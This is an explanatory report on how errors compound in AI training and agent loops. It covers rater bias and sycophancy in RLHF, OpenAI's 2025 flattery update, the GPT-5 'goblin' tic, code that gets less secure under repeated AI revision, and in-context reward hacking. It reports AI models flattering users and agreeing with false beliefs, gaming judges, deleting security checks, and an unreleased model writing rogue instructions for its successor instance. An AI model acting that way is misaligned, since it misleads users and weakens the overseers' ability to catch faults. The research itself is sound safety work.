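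The factor p(1 − p) is small when a model almost always behaves the same way. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly disappears for a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. This is true of the absolute change, but the relative change can still be large. If the model in the example had agreed only 1% of the time, its share of agreement would rise to 1.6% at β = 1 and to 7%, seven times the original rate, at β = 4. A further round of training might start from that higher rate.

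Real rewards also vary within each group, and strong optimisation favours the highest scores. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak training increases agreement. Above a β of about 0.3, however, the high-scoring corrections outweigh the rest, and training reduces agreement. Similarly, if a few flattering answers had exceptionally high scores, strong training could increase sycophancy even though corrections scored better on average.

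### What makes raters favour agreement

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap in mean reward between the two kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues measure the bias in these comparisons by the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry rule, this bias equals the gap.

Weak training can make agreement less common even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that for 90% of agreeing answers, raters prefer the answer to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are dangerously wrong, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak training reduces agreement. Raters' strong objections therefore count for more than they would in a simple tally of votes. When raters do not follow the rule exactly, the reward gap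 can even have the opposite sign from the bias, although a large enough bias guarantees that the signs match.

Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. It would apply to most ratings that companies collect from their own users, including the feedback behind ChatGPT's flattery episode in 2025.

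Three sets of human comparisons give some idea of the size of the bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how much each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

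| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers imagining that they wrote the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: raters from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for validation appeared where the user was right. Even so, if most users in the data are right, a model may still learn to associate agreement in general with reward, and may then agree with users who are wrong.

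The last column suggests that the bias depends on who rates and how the developer asks. Chatbot Arena's voters, judging answers for themselves, strongly favoured answers that supported bad moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against them. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts but doesn't confirm it, because the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and raters.

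### Evidence from reward models and trained models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score answers higher for agreeing with a user who is wrong. In their prompts, a user asked a factual question and either added a wrong guess or challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored them all with reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The two sets of instructions also produced different tones, so part of the difference in scores may reflect a preference for encouraging language.

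A separate model then wrote N answers to each prompt, and the one with the highest reward was kept. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement and decreased on the majority, where the gap favoured correction. A version of the model that had undergone RLHF was more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

The three reward models in that study had similar rates of bias despite large differences in size. Other tests found much more variation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took multiple-choice questions on which a reward model favoured the right answer, and tested whether it still did when the user suggested a wrong one. The models switched to the user's answer between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. On school arithmetic problems, two models with 8 billion parameters switched 25% and 76% of the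 time, so size alone doesn't determine the bias.

A larger objection is that most sycophancy may arise before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after training only on example answers was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest single increase after the example-answer stage was from 82% to 94%, on a test of agreement with users' opinions. It followed a later stage of training, which used automatically checkable rewards.

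Both sets of findings can be true, because the covariance formula predicts that agreement will increase where the reward favours it and decrease where it does not. The formula also predicts little change when a model already agrees almost always or almost never. One model agreed with users' opinions 92% of the time both before and after preference training. Yang and colleagues rule out biased raters as the main source of sycophancy, at least for these models, so reviewing preference data more carefully would have left most of the sycophancy in place.

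People reviewing the preference data might also find nothing wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The models learned sycophantic agreement even though the chosen and rejected answers agreed with users about equally often and the data contained no blatant flattery. Whatever caused this was spread across many pairs, so a person reading them one at a time would probably have approved each one.

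### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ × (1 if the answer agrees with a false belief, otherwise 0)

They derive the smallest λ that stops training from increasing sycophancy, and prove that the resulting model stays as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, λ is 0.5 at every β, and agreement stays at 30%. The correction prevents sycophancy from growing but does not remove any that the starting model already has.

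Applying the correction requires a program that can recognise false beliefs and detect even implied agreement with them. Training may then exploit that program's mistakes, just as it exploits the reward model's. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports another success. Its reward model combines scores for separate, named qualities, so a developer can see how much each one counts. The researchers fitted it to preferences from an AI model that was following written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the fitted reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. When they replaced that weight with a penalty and strengthened it, a user's stated liking or dislike for a piece of writing had much less influence on the rating it received. The effect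 appeared in three models and extended to kinds of text left out of training.

Other corrections have been less reliable. *One Bias After Another* describes an attempt to remove the internal signal for agreement from reward models. On the arithmetic problems, one model's rate of switching to the user's wrong answer fell from 60% to 42%, but another's rose from 76% to 89%.

Correcting one bias can also introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers, a common remedy for reward models that favour length. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. In training without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels.

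Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, where this side effect does not show. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a bias that was removed from one that shifted to another feature. Developers can tell the two apart by evaluating answers from the newly trained model and tracking several biases at once. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was published with enough evidence to make this distinction. A human reviewer therefore has to read what the corrected model writes and look for other faults besides the one that prompted the correction.

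### Raters' temporary states

Raters differ in lasting traits such as beliefs and culture, but one rater may also judge differently from one day to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could shift raters' preferences systematically. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might start to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support.

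If this happens in a share f of the labels and changes the probability of preferring the supportive answer by δ, the overall preference moves by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, raters who would have split evenly prefer the supportive answer 53% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. If the gap in the earlier example were 0.12 instead of 0.5, training would still raise a behaviour from 30% to 41% at β = 4.

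Averaging over more raters removes independent noise but not a shift in one direction. Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to notice, because raters who work for the same vendor on the same schedule give partly overlapping information. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. With one judgement each and an even split, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 independent raters. For 48, it is about 7 points, more than twice the size of the shift. Checking whether raters agree with one another does not help reveal the shift, because people who share a bias agree.

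All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the effect in RLHF data. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis with falsifiable predictions, one of which is that a rater's preference for unconditional support should grow with exposure to distressing material. Only companies that keep records of who rated what, and when, can test this.

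Fatigue is easier to document. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh, most clearly for two of the three. Their agreement with each other also fell most steeply in the later batches, which suggests that tiredness mostly added noise. Routine quality control can catch this drop, but the bias that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe might not lower agreement at all.

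### Collecting fresh labels in every round

Developers usually run RLHF more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes developers of production systems repeatedly updating the preference data and the reward model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names the Claude and Llama families as examples of repeated RLHF. Developers repeat it mainly because of over-optimisation. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like those that raters compared, so the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. New comparisons of the current model's answers should correct these scores.

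Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works. In each round of their algorithm, the latest language model writes pairs of answers, a judge labels them, a new reward model trains on the labels, and the language model trains against the resulting reward. Developers have three choices to make along the way:

- **Preference data:** use only the newest labels, pool all labels so far, or draw a fixed-size sample from every round.
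- **Reward:** use the newest reward model, or combine it with earlier ones by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their internal parameters.
- **Starting point:** return to the original model in each round, continue from the latest one, or start somewhere between the two.

The experiments ran for four rounds, with about 1,000 prompts to label in each. The language model had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, so the researchers could compare the small reward model's scores with the "true" ones throughout training.

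In the first round, over-optimisation was severe. Once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200), the true score collapsed below zero. By the fourth round, true scores stayed positive at that distance however the researchers combined the labels, as long as each round restarted from the original model. Most methods improved little after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained in every version.

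Pooling all past labels to train each new reward model worked best. This takes more computation each time, but the model is trained on both the early answers and the later attempts to exploit earlier reward models. Accumulating data also worked better than replacing it in the retraining experiments of the previous section. Combining several small reward models did no better than using the latest one, but some combinations of 160-million-parameter reward models came close to the results of pooling.

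Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice, but this discarded useful progress. When the researchers continued from the latest model instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its answers had lost so much variety that training had little to select from, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Fresh labels can also increase a reward model's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the language model's answers determine the training data for its next reward model. If the language model concentrates on answers that the reward model overrates, those answers will dominate the next set of comparisons, and retraining can reinforce the error. The danger is greatest when the reward model is too simple to represent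 what people want. In a simulation with a small reward model that retained only the 50 most recent examples, ordinary training first approached the best possible behaviour and then drifted away from it. A larger reward model could do substantially better.

One proposed remedy adjusts the training reward for the effect that each answer would have on the next reward model. Researchers tested two versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using a second AI model in place of human raters and a third to compare the results. The version that consulted the substitute rater when selecting answers won 63% of decided comparisons against standard iterated RLHF. The version that estimated the correction from successive reward models, as a real developer would have to, won 55%.

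This result and Wolf and colleagues' more encouraging one come from different conditions. A large pool of labels and regular returns to the original model limit the feedback, while a short memory and a continuous run strengthen it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for methods that train directly on preferences. If each new model supplies most of the next comparisons and becomes the new starting point, aggressive updates can drive it towards a single answer, or make it swing indefinitely when preferences are circular (people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A). More moderate settings guarantee that it settles.

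### What fresh labels cannot correct

The experiment by Wolf and colleagues treated the large reward model's judgements as correct by definition, even where they were biased. It could therefore show whether a small reward model learns to imitate the large one, but not whether the large one's judgements were right.

Suppose the first reward model gives an extra 0.5 points to answers that open with a summary, although raters do not care either way. Training at β = 1 raises the share of such answers from 30% to 41%. Raters now see more pairs in which only one answer opens with a summary, and their preferences split evenly. With enough of these labels, the next reward model learns to give opening summaries no extra points.

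Now suppose the feature is agreement with false beliefs, and raters really do prefer it 62% of the time. The same increase again gives them more pairs to compare, and they choose agreement in 62% of them. With more labels from the same raters, the next reward model estimates the gap of 0.5 more precisely and so reproduces their bias more closely.

Whether the bias then compounds depends on the starting point of each round. The table continues the example at β = 1, assuming the second reward model has fully corrected its misreading.

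| Round | Misreading, restart from original model | Misreading, continue from latest model | Shared bias, restart from original model | Shared bias, continue from latest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 30% | 41% | 41% | 54% |
| 3 | 30% | 41% | 41% | 66% |
| 4 | 30% | 41% | 41% | 76% |

Restarting limits amplification of the shared bias to one round's worth. Continuing from the latest model accumulates the amplification from each round, so four weak rounds have the same effect as one run at β = 4. If raters are indifferent to a misread feature, correcting the misreading does not undo the feature's spread, because the new reward does not penalize it.

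The example assumes that raters' preferences stay fixed, but they could get worse, since RLHF can also make wrong answers harder to recognise. Replacing people with AI raters would help only if the AI did not share the bias, and in *From Constitutions to Control* it did. Using different people or different instructions may help more, as the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests. However, a developer first has to notice the problem, and developers usually test a new version by asking people whether they prefer it to the old one. If the new version flatters more, testers who share the raters' bias will tend to prefer it.

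## Two cases from ChatGPT: flattery in 2025 and goblins in 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a more flattering version of ChatGPT on some users, who preferred it. A year later, the company traced an unusual tendency to mention goblins through several generations of its models. OpenAI published an account of each case, so readers can follow both from the training reward to the model's release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

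GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers often test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into a single update. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the finished model.

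The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

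A calculation with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on users' reactions. If users' reactions have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the combined gap is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1. At w = 0.2 the gap is −0.4. A change that raises w to 0.3 brings the gap to −0.1, so training still discourages flattery. A second change of the same size raises w to 0.4 and the gap to +0.2. If the starting model flatters in 30% of answers, training at β = 4 produces flattery in 8% of answers at w = 0.2, 22% at w = 0.3 and 49% at w = 0.4. A developer who tested either change alone would see flattery in 22% of answers, still below the starting 30%.

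OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A person who clicks thumbs-up rates one reply soon after reading it, often before finding out whether the advice was any good.

Before release, OpenAI checked the update with fixed test sets, safety tests, hands-on trials by expert staff and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The test sets generally gave good results. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The A/B test also gave good results, but its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal used to train the update. It could therefore show that training had made the model more pleasing to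 users, but not whether its answers deserved their approval.

The A/B test was another round of selection. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company narrowed many candidate versions to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, then tested those on users. Users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

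OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss its sycophancy. If so, reviewers had identified the actual error before launch. OpenAI still released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest miss was that OpenAI had let automated tests and A/B results overrule the human checks.

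The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about unearned praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

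The A/B test had therefore favoured a model that the public rejected within days. One plausible reason is that users can find praise for their own ideas sincere, whereas people comparing answers online could see that ChatGPT praised almost everything. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, so they don't show that the average user had stopped liking the flattery.

### New release rules and remaining flattery

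OpenAI changed its release rules as well as the model. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes, with their known limitations. The first change matters most here because human reviewers had warned about the update but lacked the authority to stop it.

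The rollback removed only the latest increase in flattery. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. The restored version, from late March, was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because reverting further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. When a single update combines many changes, undoing one error can mean losing unrelated improvements.

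GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less. PCW Plus' Hungarian news report *Egy korszak véget ér* cites OpenAI measurements in which sycophantic answers to targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Some users disliked the change and called the new model cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore still had commercial reasons to please users after the new release rules took effect.

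Sycophancy is not confined to ChatGPT. Willison quotes a 2026 report in which Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots at first rejected an obvious falsehood but accepted it after several rounds of pushback. AI companies have reportedly made substantial changes since then.

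### Creature words in the GPT-5 models

The second case began with a similar complaint. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users found it oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. A single "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming, and the company saw no particular cause for alarm in these increases, which started from a low level.

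By March 2026, the habit had become much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. The words were especially common among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". PC Gamer reported that goblin mentions under this setting had risen by 3,881% since GPT-5.2, to about 40 times the earlier level. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as one without the setting. Even so, a third of the mentions came from conversations without it.

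To find the cause, OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, which did not explain the mentions in other answers. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the instructions during training and found that mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers with a mention doubled from 4% to 8%, the share of other answers with one might also double, from 0.05% to 0.1%. ChatGPT gives 39 other answers for every Nerdy one, so the smaller increase would still account for about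 a third of the additional mentions.

OpenAI describes the resulting feedback loop in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
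5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

The fourth step lets the habit continue without its original cause. Once the words are in the example answers, a model can learn them without the Nerdy instructions or the reward behind them. This is retraining on selected output, as in the theory of curation, except that a program did the selecting and nobody intended it to favor goblin words.

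OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures in one version of GPT-5.4 dropped. The company also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy setting, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did outside that setting. OpenAI's employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex.

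The company then added an instruction to Codex telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found this odd instruction after the model's release, and that the discussion that followed apparently prompted OpenAI to publish its explanation. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the model, so Codex users could get the goblins back by deleting the instruction.

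OpenAI's evidence for the loop is strong but incomplete. The audit found a biased reward, the tracking showed that the habit spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded, and the fine-tuning data included examples containing the words. OpenAI does not report training a second GPT-5.5 without those examples, which would show how much of the inherited habit came from them.

Independent experiments support the claim that habits can spread in this way. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 120 trained versions of two small language models. Each version learned one of four habits (mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy or cheating on coding tests) under one of 15 standing instructions. Some habits stayed with the instruction used in training, and others spread to almost every instruction tested. Habits generally spread less when the training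 instruction moved the model further from its default state (the correlation between this distance and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other). However, these models learned from example answers, while OpenAI's goblins first spread through reinforcement learning.

### Noticing an error and finding its cause

In both cases, people noticed a problem that the routine tests had missed, and the failures came after that. With GPT-4o, expert testers objected before the launch, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval. With the goblins, nobody overruled a warning, but about four months passed between the first measurement and the discovery of the cause.

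In the running model, a caught error leaves the loop. The expert testers' warning did not stop the April update, so it added nothing to the detection rate d. A caught error also has to be repaired before the next round begins. If an error grows by 50% per round and finding its cause takes three rounds, it is about 3.4 times as common by the time the repair starts.

The available fixes also differed. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within a day because it had an earlier version ready, though that version had some of the same fault. Going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would have meant giving up a new model generation over a verbal tic. Filtering the training data could help later models, but GPT-5.5 had already learned from the unfiltered examples.

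### What goblins can reveal about less visible errors

Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to study because a program can count a word in every response. Once OpenAI knew which words to look for, it could trace the habit from a reward in one setting to other settings and then into the next model's training data. Harmful errors, such as a false belief or a careless way of checking code, could spread the same way if the reward favoured them and developers reused the answers in training.

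Another error could spread at a different speed or to a different extent. In one of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a model learned each habit under a playful persona, and the researchers measured how much more common the habit was under that persona than under other instructions. When they first used ordinary web text to train the playful persona to respond more like the default one, this gap shrank from 26 percentage points to under 6 for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on coding tests, but only from 62 to 51 for goblins. A developer who used goblins to judge whether a persona's habits would stay confined could therefore have been badly misled about the other two. In the researchers' reinforcement learning experiments, however, a penalty for changing a reference persona cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every instruction tested, while keeping the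 gains in accuracy.

The goblin case is also weak evidence of how many other habits developers have missed, since people noticed this one because it was odd. Even then, the first count depended on a researcher who happened to ask for two particular words. Later searches found other tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so even a word count required judging context. The four-month delay may not be typical of serious errors either. A dangerous fault might get more attention once someone saw it, but it might also take much longer to notice.

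Some of the most serious problems in 2025 occurred in long, private conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, including three deaths. These cases do not establish how much of the harm flattery caused. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. In March, Altman had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, but a few emails could not show how widespread the problem was.

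OpenAI has since begun to report misbehaviour before fully explaining or fixing it. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) describes six incidents that the company disclosed in September. In 27 cases during training, an unreleased model that was summarising its progress on a long task wrote what amounted to rogue instructions for the instance that would continue the work. Counting a suspicious word does little to catch such an error, because someone has to read the summaries and recognise what the instructions would do.

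## Loops inside a single task: repeated revision and groups of agents

The rogue instructions that OpenAI disclosed in September could spread without any training step. Errors can too, when a model revises its own draft or when an agent acts, reads the result and acts again. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, but errors persist in whatever the model reads next, such as a draft, a codebase or a message. Each round is so short that dozens can pass before a person checks the work.

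### Security flaws in repeatedly revised code

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, measured how initially secure code changes when a model repeatedly tries to improve it. They took ten samples of C and Java code, for tasks such as storing passwords and building database queries, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row under each of four kinds of request: make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or simply make it better. They then searched all 400 revised samples for vulnerabilities, using scanning tools and manual review.

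The average sample had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Requests for features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to 67 and requests for security to 38, which is still almost four per starting sample. About 27% of the security revisions made the code safer, mostly in the first three rounds, by adding missing checks. Later security revisions often replaced standard cryptographic functions with faulty custom versions, or added layers of protection that did not fit together.

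In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, the average number of vulnerabilities rose by 2.6 from the first rounds to the middle ones and by only 1.5 from the middle to the last, which suggests that they accumulate more slowly in later rounds, not faster as the paper says. With a loop gain of 0.8 and 1.4 new flaws per round, the running model gives averages of 2.0, 4.6 and 6.0, close to the measured values, and the count would level off at 7. On this reading, the code gets worse because every revision adds flaws and later revisions remove only some of them, but three averages are too few to show whether this is right. The paper also reports a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds but doesn't state the baseline, which cannot be the original code because that had no known flaws.

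Shukla and colleagues recommend that a developer review the code between rounds, with no more than three AI-only rounds in a row. They did not test this, because they left people out of the experiment to isolate the AI's effect. In the fitted model, a reviewer who caught 60% of the flaws in every round would hold the average number of flaws at about 2 instead of 7. Early review may also be easier. In one case, when first asked to make the code faster, the AI removed a check on the size of a memory request, a change that a reviewer comparing the two versions might well notice. By round ten, the same function contained complex pointer arithmetic that risked overwriting other data. The limit of three rounds has less support, since the samples already had about two vulnerabilities each in the first rounds.

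### Rejecting revisions that remove safeguards

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline across 96 chains of ten revisions by GPT-4o. By the tenth round, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than the starting code. With prompts that asked for better security, the rate was 28.6%. These figures include flaws of every severity. When the researchers counted only critical and high-severity flaws in code revised by three other models, 4.2% to 10.5% of chains got worse.

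An obvious remedy is to scan each revision and reject any that adds a known type of vulnerability. In tests with GPT-5-Nano, this rule stopped the number of detected vulnerabilities from rising, but that was guaranteed because the researchers measured the result with the same scanner. A separate AI reviewer found hidden security damage in 20.8% of the scanned chains, compared with 12.5% of chains without any protection. If each method ran on 96 chains, as in the study's other tests, that is 20 chains against 12, a difference that chance could explain. Either way, the scan did not prevent the damage. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted the function that validated users' input. The scanner searches for known bad patterns, and the deletion left none for it to match.

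The SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system therefore protects the safeguards directly. Before each revision, it lists the functions and code patterns that security depends on. It accepts the new version only if the tests pass, the scanner finds no new vulnerabilities, the change is small enough and every essential safeguard remains. After a rejection, the model tries again with a record of what went wrong. Hidden damage fell to 2.1% of chains, but the task completion rate fell to 77%, compared with 100% when nothing could be rejected.

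No person took part in these loops, and the main evidence of hidden damage was the AI reviewer's judgements, though the researchers manually confirmed three example cases. The result still implies that human reviewers need to compare each version with the previous one, because the new code alone does not show which safeguards were removed.

### In-context reward hacking

Training a model against a flawed reward model can raise the scores its answers receive while the answers get worse. The same thing can happen without training when a model repeatedly revises its work to get a higher score from a judge. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

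*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this effect with 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 played both author and judge. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 against written criteria and suggested changes, then the author rewrote the essay, and the cycle repeated five times. Human graders used the same criteria, and no grader saw more than one version of the same essay.

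The judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. As the revisions continued, the judge's scores rose far above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas in which the human graders agreed that the essays kept improving.

Sharing the same history seems to have led author and judge to misread the criteria in the same way. When the same model scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the judge's general taste does not explain the gap. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. GPT-4 showed a smaller effect, and both models are now old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. Having someone judge the latest draft without the history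 is still an easy remedy. The study did not test whether a person who follows every revision loses independence in the same way.

Revision can also cause harm that the judge does not score. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by another team in which repeatedly rewriting tweets to increase engagement also made them more toxic.

### Accumulated errors in long tasks

Newer models still accumulate errors over long tasks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of edits in which the second edit should undo the first. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them again. After ten pairs, three of the leading models of the time had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, across documents from 52 professional fields.

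About 80% of the damage came from occasional failures that each lowered the score by at least 10 percentage points. Between 38% and 55% of the three leading models' runs had at least one such failure. Most pairs of edits therefore went well, and a spot check of one or two would usually have missed the damage. The losses also slowed instead of compounding. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first pair of edits and 0.6 in the tenth, although its score was still falling after 50 pairs. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and reports that Python files lost less than 1% on average.

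Coding agents do worse when they build on their own earlier work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent developed software features in two to ten stages, with no feedback between stages. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of features. This drop is weak evidence that errors spread, because a feature needs every stage to work, so the success rate would fall even if failures were independent.

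On the same task and stage, agents passed the tests for newly requested behaviour 72.6% of the time if they had succeeded at the previous stage, and 29.0% if they had failed. The gap may arise because agents that fail once are weaker, but AI judges traced 72.9% of later failures at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage. The judges' labels matched a human reviewer's in every sampled case.

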